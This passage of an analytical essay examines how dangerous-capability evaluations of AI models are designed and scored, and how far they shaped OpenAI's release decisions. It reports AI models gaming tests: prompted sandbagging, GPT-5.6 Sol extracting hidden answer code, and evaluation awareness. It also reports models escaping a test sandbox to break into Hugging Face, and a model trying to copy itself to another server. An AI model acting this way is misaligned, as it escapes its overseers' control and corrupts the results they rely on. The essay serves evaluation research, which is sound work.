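*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of practice for the field, reports that Ahmed and colleagues found the community relied heavily on trust and reputation and risked a monoculture of ideas. Anthropic's October 2025 risk assessment shows how close the connections can be. Karnofsky, an early advocate of if-then commitments, helped write it, and METR, which had proposed written safety policies, reviewed it. Such reviewers may be very good at finding mistakes in an argument, but they are less likely to question a premise they have shared with the authors for years.

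Forecasting is one way shared assumptions affect the meaning of a score. Grill describes studies in which experts predict when models will reach a certain accuracy on a well-known benchmark. If models reach it early, people cite the result as evidence that dangerous abilities are arriving faster than expected. The result shows that the experts underestimated progress on that benchmark, but not that the benchmark has much to do with danger, which people who already expect danger may assume.

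The community is less uniform than this description suggests. Barnett and Thiergart, Righetti, and Karnofsky all take catastrophic risk seriously, but they disagree about what a failed test shows and what should follow from it. The field also used to have one main donor, but by a forum author's own count in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government funding exceeded philanthropy from around 2023. Ahmed and colleagues give outsiders a reason to check the community's claims for themselves, but they don't show that the claims are wrong, since a belief may be true however people came to hold it.

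### When alarming results bring publicity

Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie according to ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, wants evaluations to guide policy but thinks the incentives around them are bad. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that a frightening ability gets attention almost regardless of how often it appears. A model that schemes against its users makes nearly as good a headline if it does so in 1% of trials as in 50%. Testers therefore have a reason to look for dramatic results but little reason to work out exactly how often they occur.

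Developers can also benefit from a report that a model plans and deceives, because it makes their claim to be close to human-level AI more believable. They decide which testers get access and which findings to feature. People accused OpenAI of a publicity stunt when it held back GPT-2. Leicht worries that evaluations will lose political support if they look like part of a company's public relations, though he does not say that anyone invents results.

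Many results can also be read in opposite ways. Suppose a model tries to copy itself to another server after testers tell it to pursue its goal at all costs. People who were already worried will stress that it tried, and sceptics that testers more or less asked it to. Leicht compares this to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. He doubts the two sides could agree on a threshold for withholding a model while they read the same result so differently.

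He also thinks that if developers keep publishing worrying results and then releasing the models anyway, people will conclude that such results don't matter. Up to a point, this is reasonable. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each alarming result means a 20% chance of serious harm after release, or that such results mean nothing. After five releases with alarming results and no serious harm, the chance that the results mean something falls from 50% to about 25%.

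That calculation is fair only if the warnings were about the released models. If testers meant that later models would be dangerous, five releases without incident are almost no evidence against the warnings, and the audience has drawn the wrong conclusion. Leicht therefore wants evaluations to state whether they concern the current model or the direction of progress, and to lead to a recommendation, from "don't release" to "release without limits". People could then check who had raised a false alarm.

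When Leicht used OpenAI's o1 model as an example, he thought evaluation results had no tangible effect on deployment. That is no longer true in general, since OpenAI restricted the more advanced abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex after treating it as High in cybersecurity. The public has not simply become indifferent, either. In 2026, ChinaTalk found AI far more politically prominent than six months earlier, and mentioned "models on the loose" among the reasons. But those are incidents, so their effect on public opinion does not show that people have started paying more attention to test scores.

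### Incentives to overstate and to understate

Much of this criticism grew out of work on commercial benchmarks, on which a company nearly always wants a high score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 studies of benchmark problems and mostly leaves out tests in which people probe a model directly. These studies describe benchmarks as marketing tools that attract customers and investors. A high score on a dangerous-capability test can attract the same attention, but it can also lead to delay, expensive safeguards and demands for regulation.

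| Who | What a more alarming result can bring | What a less alarming result can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prestige, investment, interest from buyers of security tools | Earlier and wider release, lower costs, less pressure for regulation |
| Outside tester | Press coverage and demand for further tests | Good relations with the company that grants access |
| Safety campaigner | Evidence that action is urgent | Very little |
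| Opponent of regulation | Very little | Evidence that new rules are unnecessary |

People who want stronger precautions can also be tempted to select evidence. One contributor to *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that telling newcomers only what will make them take the danger seriously can be more cooperative than telling them everything. The contributor concedes that this reasoning is not a solid basis for decisions.

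A dishonest developer could make a model appear less capable than it is. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on dangerous-capability tests while performing normally on harmless ones. The researchers could also train models to hide a particular ability or aim for a chosen score. The experiment does not show that any company has done this, and a company would rarely need to, because it could get a lower score by putting less effort into elicitation.

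A company's incentives can also reverse at the threshold. Suppose each point on a 100-point test is worth $1 million in prestige, the threshold is 80, and crossing it costs $30 million in safeguards and lost sales. A score of 79 is then worth $79 million, while even a perfect score is worth only $70 million after costs, so the company would prefer a model that scores just below the threshold. Now suppose the company has already built the safeguards for an earlier model, so crossing costs only $5 million. Any score above 84 is then worth more than a score of 79, and the company has a reason to announce that it has crossed the threshold.

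On this reasoning, outsiders should be most suspicious when a company finds that a model is just below a threshold none of its models has crossed. Once the safeguards exist, they should worry more about exaggeration. OpenAI's findings on hacking fit this pattern. The company called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "very capable" but below High. A few months later, Sam Altman said that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High, a plainer claim than the one in the system card. However, the same sequence would have occurred if OpenAI's models had simply improved and the company had reported each result honestly, so the published findings cannot show which explanation is correct.

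### What real incidents can and cannot settle

Defenders of the tests can reply that some dangerous abilities have now appeared outside them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. This was evidence that the models could attack a real company, and nobody had to infer it from a test puzzle. The evidence doesn't depend on who designed the earlier tests or what they hoped to gain. It also counts against the idea that companies are just inventing dangers to impress investors.

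Grill's argument can hold even if hacking ability is real, though. An incident shows that a model did something once, with particular tools and under particular conditions, but not how often it would succeed or how much it would help a criminal with little skill. For biological weapons, waiting for an incident would defeat the purpose of testing, so companies will have to keep relying on substitutes. Their control over which substitutes to use matters most in such cases, where no incident can correct their choice.

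The critique also helps explain which abilities companies test for. OpenAI limits its framework to severe harms that are new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model that made it cheaper to monitor political opponents, or that slowly worsened discrimination in hiring, would probably fall outside these criteria however well it performed. The limits are defensible, since a framework that covered every harm might give too little attention to the worst ones. But OpenAI set them itself, and no test result could show whether they are right.

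Grill recommends publishing conflicts of interest, the assumptions behind a test and the views its designers set aside. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer could list the abilities it considered testing but rejected, and explain why. Outsiders could then dispute the choice of abilities as well as the scores.

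## How much test design changes the result

Grill's recommendation to publish the assumptions behind a test matters mainly if the scores depend on them. In recent tests, changes in design moved some results by less than a percentage point and others by a factor of more than 20.

Some design choices make the score a less accurate estimate of a quantity that everyone agrees they want to know. For example, testers may make too few attempts to estimate a success rate well, which they can fix by making more. Other choices change which quantity is measured. A model's chance of succeeding in one attempt is different from its chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and either can be the right one to measure, depending on the risk being assessed. A developer that uses the wrong one has misunderstood that risk, and more careful measurement won't fix the mistake.

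### Which tasks the model attempts

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on several kinds of hacking task. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. The first, The Last Ones, requires taking over a company's network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. It never finished the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

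Someone could therefore truthfully say that the model succeeded 73%, 30% or 0% of the time. The challenges test separate skills, while the ranges test whether the model can combine them. The 0% result is especially hard to interpret because the model got stuck on the ordinary computing sections of Cooling Tower. That makes its failure weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

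The ranges also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Success on such a range would therefore not settle whether a model had reached OpenAI's High threshold.

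*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared how much the choice of benchmark and the choice of harness affect results. It tested six leading models on four general safety benchmarks, which measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses the right requests. None of them tests dangerous capabilities. Each model answered the questions directly and through three harnesses, producing 60,112 scored answers. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation, and the choice of harness explained 0.5%. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because each benchmark defines a "safe" answer differently.

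### The harness

Two of the three harnesses in that study had little effect on average. One let the model work in steps with simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's answer. Each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent.

The third harness split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and then combined the answers. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, apparently in large part because the sub-questions usually left out the multiple-choice options. In a separate experiment with 4,400 answers, removing the options from the same questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points. On sycophancy, for example, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7% with options to 53.3% without. Some of that gap may come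 from the scoring, since a program checked the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judged the open ones. Because the third harness partly changed the test, the lower score does not show that it made the models less safe.

The averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so a developer can't assume that a harness's effect on one model applies to another. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether a combined score is useless or very good. Gringras advises against basing release decisions on such a score.

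Harnesses can matter much more when a task is long and the model has to remember what it has learned. The clearest figures come from ARC-AGI-3, a general benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that does not test dangerous capabilities. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

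Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The gap between the harnesses was about 36 points with both on the maximum setting and more than 80 with both on the low setting. Changing the reasoning setting moved the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but by about three in the other. The two harnesses would therefore give a tester opposite impressions of whether extra reasoning helps.

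In July, OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The company had also credited compaction for GPT-5.2-Codex's record on hacking challenges. It benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

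ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because the standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the second setup is usually closer to what a customer or an attacker would have. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is an error. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including its own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

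### How many attempts, and how much computing

Suppose a developer's threshold is a 50% chance of carrying out a certain attack, and the model succeeds in 10% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so the model crosses the threshold if the test allows ten attempts but not if it allows only one. The single-attempt figure suits a target that locks intruders out after one failure, and the ten-attempt figure suits a target that an attacker can try repeatedly without anyone noticing.

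The 65% figure also assumes that the model has the same chance of solving every task. If it instead never solves half the tasks and solves each of the others 20% of the time, it still averages 10% in single attempts. With ten attempts at each task, it would solve about 45% of the set and stay below the threshold. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, extra attempts add nothing. Testers therefore have to run the repeated attempts, because they can't work out the result from the single-attempt average.

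Repeated attempts also help more when someone can tell which one worked. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit up to 999 answers to a task. In one condition the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been saved. Repeated submissions improved results on all five benchmarks in the main experiment. Feedback helped most on a set of expert exam questions and a set of software repairs. A hacker normally knows at once whether an attack has worked, but a novice following a laboratory procedure may not find out for days. A test with instant feedback is therefore more realistic for hacking than for biology.

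Results also depend on the length of each attempt, which testers usually limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the strongest models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that would take a human expert roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed at the same rate on tasks that would take an expert 14 hours. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have given every model a score of zero.

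On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern on the two ranges, with no sign of levelling off. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an illustrative example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold. AISI did not report a case in which a larger budget changed a decision. But many attackers could afford the larger budget, since an attempt with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Testers pay more in total because they need to run many tasks and repeat them.

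A low token cap is a mistake if a developer wants to rule out an ability, but it can be useful for tracking progress. AISI kept its cap of 2.5 million tokens when it estimated how fast hacking ability was growing, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task they could manage. But for models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

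Extra computing does not improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual computing budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a wide range of budgets to show what both a well-funded attacker and someone with little money could achieve.

### Safeguards on or off

Evaluators can test a model with its safeguards on, which measures what an ordinary user can get from it, or with them off, which measures what it could do for someone who stole it or got round its refusals. A developer needs both figures to know how much the safeguards reduce the risk, but public results seldom include the same test run both ways.

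METR received GPT-5.6 Sol in its final form and in a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions, but did not report separate scores for them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in one test, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. This result compares the behaviour of two different models, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards changed what either could do. Amazon's radiological retest can't isolate the effect of safeguards either, because the company had changed the model's training as well as its filter. To isolate that effect, testers would have to give the same people the same model and tasks with the safeguards on and then off.

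Refusals can also distort a test of ability. If testers count a refusal as a failure, they may conclude that a model can't do something when it only declined to. Refusals are also difficult to recognise. Gringras found that using a simple keyword search to identify them would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

### How testers score cheating

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected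 answer.

| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Scoring cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may understate its ability. Scoring it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval for that estimate extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

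The best rule for scoring cheating depends on the danger being tested. A model that fakes a research result has not done the research, so a tester measuring whether it could automate AI development has good reason to count the attempt as a failure. In a hacking test, finding a flaw in the test environment may be a sign of the skill being measured. The estimates also contain ordinary error. METR may miss some cheating, and it believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

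### Comparison groups and endpoints

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Earlier hands-on studies, including Anthropic's, had been small, short or both. Luca Righetti, a senior author, had previously proposed testing whether AI could help non-experts make a virus.

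Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of the three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, so AI appeared to be no help. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. In that analysis, people with AI were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), so AI appeared to give a modest benefit.

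The two results are more compatible than they look. On the main endpoint, people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as those without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval and the pooled estimate's interval both include no effect and more than a doubling. The main endpoint also covers the whole core sequence, while the pooled estimate covers a typical single task. Nobody could have chosen the main endpoint to suit the data, but it rests on only nine successes. The pooled estimate uses more of the evidence, but the researchers chose its method afterwards.

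The results favoured AI more clearly when the researchers measured progress in smaller steps. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. This is useful evidence about a danger that builds up gradually, because someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve, but it is weaker evidence about the danger of a completed virus, which the main endpoint came closer to measuring.

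The choice of comparison group also affects how large AI's effect appears. On the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference of 13.5 percentage points was not statistically significant. Without the internet group, readers could mistake the 68.8% success rate for the effect of AI. A comparison with people who had no internet would measure the combined effect of the internet and AI. Among those who attended nearly every session, the gap was 17 points and statistically significant. But people chose whether to keep attending, so random assignment gives that comparison less protection against other differences between the groups.

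The choice of human reference also matters on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says humans can solve the games completely, and it bases its standard for each level on the median number of moves among only the people who finished that level. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% looks fairly close to human performance if the reference is 48%, but far from it if the reference is 100%.

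Hong and colleagues measured how much help these novices got from the models, which may be much less than the models could give. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and people who used AI more did no better at cell culture. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. An attacker might be more skilled at prompting, and newer models are more capable.

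### What small samples can show

The biology trial was also too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect, Hong and colleagues calculated. Even if AI had doubled the odds, the trial would most likely have found "no significant difference", so a developer could not use that finding to rule out a doubling.

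Tests without human participants often have small samples too. After its April tests, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, and this one finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts instead of three. It looks as though the success rate doubled. A Wilson interval shows how uncertain each rate is. If *p* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of attempts, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

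Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten with a rate of about 31% to 83%. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

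Other evidence also suggests that the newer version was better. It was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI. The ten attempts at The Last Ones are weak evidence on their own, particularly about the size of the improvement. By the same formula, a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 28%.

Testers can reduce this kind of error by running more attempts, at a predictable cost. If they can't afford more, they can still publish an uncertainty interval, though few do so on ordinary benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. An interval covers only chance variation between attempts, so it would not have shown that a token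 cap was too low.

### When a model recognises the test

Extra attempts also can't correct for evaluation awareness. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks when it doesn't detect a test and 20% when it does, and that it detects the test half the time. Its score will settle at 40%, and running the test 1,000 times will only make that figure more precise. The bias could also go the other way if the model performs better when it detects a test.

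There is little direct evidence on whether current models deliberately underperform in evaluations. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not estimate how this affected the time horizon or report that the model had deliberately underperformed. The cheating METR found would have raised the score if it had gone unnoticed. The 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted models to underperform does not show how often a model would do so unprompted.

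METR also warned that better behaviour in future tests might be a bad sign. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to catch it. If a later model showed far fewer problems, METR would worry that training had taught it to avoid detection. METR thinks checking this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Claims about evaluation awareness also depend on test design. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that such claims need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. Without a denominator, a statement that a model "recognised the test" could refer to one transcript in a thousand or to most of them.

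### Whether different scores lead to different decisions

A large change in a score does not always change a decision. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of 24, but METR still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This was a sensible way to handle an unreliable measurement, although the other scores presumably also depended on the harnesses and budgets used in testing.

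A small change in test design can change the verdict if a fixed rule derives it from the score. Gekker and colleagues recommend asking, before designing a test, whether experts will analyse the results or a system will produce the verdict automatically. Unlike an automatic rule, experts can allow for a low token cap or a weak harness, but advocates of fixed triggers distrust that discretion.

Researchers could measure how often test design would change a verdict by rescoring the tests from past releases under many combinations of attempts, budgets and scoring rules, and applying the company's written threshold each time. Gringras did something similar for research findings. The harness that split up questions lowered measured safety in all 18 combinations of the main analytic choices. The harness with a critic had a much less consistent effect, slightly lowering measured safety in the main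 analysis but significantly improving it in 74.2% of a wider set of 384 combinations. A developer could report the share of combinations in which its model crosses a threshold. For OpenAI's models, only people with access to the unpublished indicative scores could do this.

Rescoring would test the rules but not the reviewers who apply them. To test the reviewers, researchers could give experienced ones a file on the same model and randomly vary the number of attempts behind the reported success rate. Half would read that the model succeeds in 10% of single attempts, and half that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. If the second group recommended stronger safeguards, the number of attempts would have changed the decision. But the reviewers would know that no real launch depended on their answer, so they might be more cautious than a company's staff.

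A company could run a more realistic version during its own releases. It would test each model under two designs chosen in advance, and its advisory group would write down a finding after seeing the first set of results but before seeing the second. Each case would show whether the second set changed a real finding. Because a company has only a few major releases a year, it might take several companies to produce enough cases.

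## Whether results decided OpenAI's releases

Without an experiment of that kind, outsiders can only compare what OpenAI measured, what it concluded and what it did next. A result determined OpenAI's action if its rules allowed only one response to that result. A result narrowed the options if it ruled out only some kinds of release, such as one without extra safeguards. If OpenAI would have released the model in the same way whatever the tests found, the result only justified a choice made on other grounds. These three cases can look alike from outside because each ends with a score, a rating and a release.

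### ChatGPT agent and the biology tests

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could operate a web browser and other tools for its user. As a precaution, the company treated it as having High capability in biology. OpenAI had announced in June that its models were approaching that threshold and that it was strengthening its safeguards, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

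Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the High rating, which rested on an uncertain result, meant that OpenAI could release the model only with safeguards against misuse, which it was already preparing. OpenAI may also have been more willing to rate the model High because the safeguards were nearly finished. The dates of the internal Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report would help to show whether the rating or the safeguards came first.

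OpenAI's framework omits the indicative scores, but the company has since published the four for a High rating in biology in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These scores come from the performance of human experts. The table compares them with the scores of Astra, the flagship model of September 2026, and two cheaper models released later that month.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as successes | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
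|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Astra is above three of the four thresholds with that adjustment and two without it. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are each above two. OpenAI treated all three models as High, so the rating does not seem to depend on a fixed number of passes. The company also thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and says laboratory studies with people could still change its conclusion.

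Astra stayed below the preliminary thresholds on all four of OpenAI's current tests for a Critical rating in biology, so OpenAI kept the High safeguards. On one test, predicting how well variants of a harmless virus assemble, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI was developing replacements for its older tests before it began testing Astra, but it could have set the thresholds after testing began. A dated record of the thresholds would show whether OpenAI chose them before it had the results.

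### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, critics accepted the rating but disagreed about what it required. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reports that safety experts said OpenAI had not put in place the required protection against the model's own misbehaviour during large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability.

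If the critics were right, the High rating alone required OpenAI to apply the protection. On OpenAI's reading, staff also had to make a finding about the model's autonomy. That makes some sense, since a model that soon gets stuck without human help has fewer opportunities to do damage unnoticed. But OpenAI was less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It treated the model as High for hacking without waiting for firm proof, yet left the protection out because autonomy had not been demonstrated. A failed or missing demonstration is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, for the reasons Barnett and Thiergart gave. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have applied the protection.

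Because of the result, OpenAI limited outside access to GPT-5.3-Codex's more advanced abilities to users in its trusted-access programme. The result's effect on use inside OpenAI depended on how the company interpreted one phrase. A memo setting out that interpretation, written before anyone knew the model's scores, would support OpenAI's account. If staff first adopted the interpretation after the High rating, it would look more like a way to avoid an inconvenient requirement. OpenAI's tests of the model's autonomy would also matter, as would the score it would have accepted as demonstrating autonomy.

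### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's next important cybersecurity rating was for GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) treats the model as High in both cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI had first released the model to a small group of trusted partners. It said it limited that preview at the request of the US government, so a restricted release does not always result from a company's own threshold.

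Twelve days after the July card, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype had broken into Hugging Face. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers that block such work in its products. The models could install software only through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server, used it to reach the internet, and stole test solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

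Several experts told Nolan that this appeared to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed, but noted that the definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not be severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question directly, but promised to review the incident with its Safety Advisory Group after the investigation. On 7 August it still described GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

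The break-in was more direct evidence of real hacking ability than any puzzle score, but it did not change the model's published rating. OpenAI's position is defensible, because one successful attack does not show that a model could break into "many" hardened systems. However, the model's reduced refusals are a poor reason to discount the attack, since OpenAI prefers to measure capabilities with refusals reduced. The minutes of the promised review would show whether the advisory group considered a Critical rating and why it decided against one.

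The incident had a larger effect on training. OpenAI immediately paused the use of its strongest models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then decided case by case what could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

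### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Astra had no part in the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

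OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, although version 2 requires it to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August the company said that some training and evaluations met the new requirements, but that a significant number of workloads were still paused. Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends partly on when the duty to halt began. It had treated ChatGPT agent as High while unsure whether the model reached that level. If it had done the same with Astra for Critical, the duty would have begun on 7 August. OpenAI could reply that it specified stricter controls that day, and that the rule requires it only to specify adequate safeguards before continuing, not to have all of them in place.

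On 1 September OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical, which meant the strictest rule clearly applied. In the same post OpenAI said that the safeguards were now good enough for release, so it already considered the rule's conditions met.

It is hard to say how much of the August slowdown the test results caused, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face incident. The company linked the two-week training pause to that incident. It linked one other step specifically to the 7 August finding: extending required monitoring from training and evaluations to all use of Astra with tools. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI gave both developments as reasons for slowing down. A list of paused workloads, with the reason and date for each, would separate the two causes.

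### What Astra's scores showed

OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, which it used to test for High capability, because models were scoring close to the maximum. It relied on harder tests for Critical capability, some run by the outside firm Irregular.

| Test | What the model had to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into attacks | 100% | 78.5% |
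| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code, with four attempts at each | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's own systems | 10 | 1 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, in 226 challenges | 86 | 34 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete 10 long attacks, counting any success | 9 | 6 |

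The ExploitBench scores come from runs without production safeguards, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. They also count only the best of five attempts at each flaw, so they measure what a persistent attacker could get from an unrestricted model. OpenAI thought Astra's perfect score might be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a 2024 flaw that it recalled.

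OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it could not have memorized.

In the tests closest to the definition of Critical, Astra attacked real, widely used software in a laboratory. Staff gave it a goal, the source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to delegate to. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, though experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a hardened operating system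 within 12 hours.

Either of two conditions is enough for a Critical rating. The first requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems, and the second concerns new attacks on hardened targets by a model given only a general goal. The laboratory attacks are good evidence for the second condition. They are weaker evidence for the first, because OpenAI reports supervising "several" such evaluations but describes two, so readers don't know how often Astra failed. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

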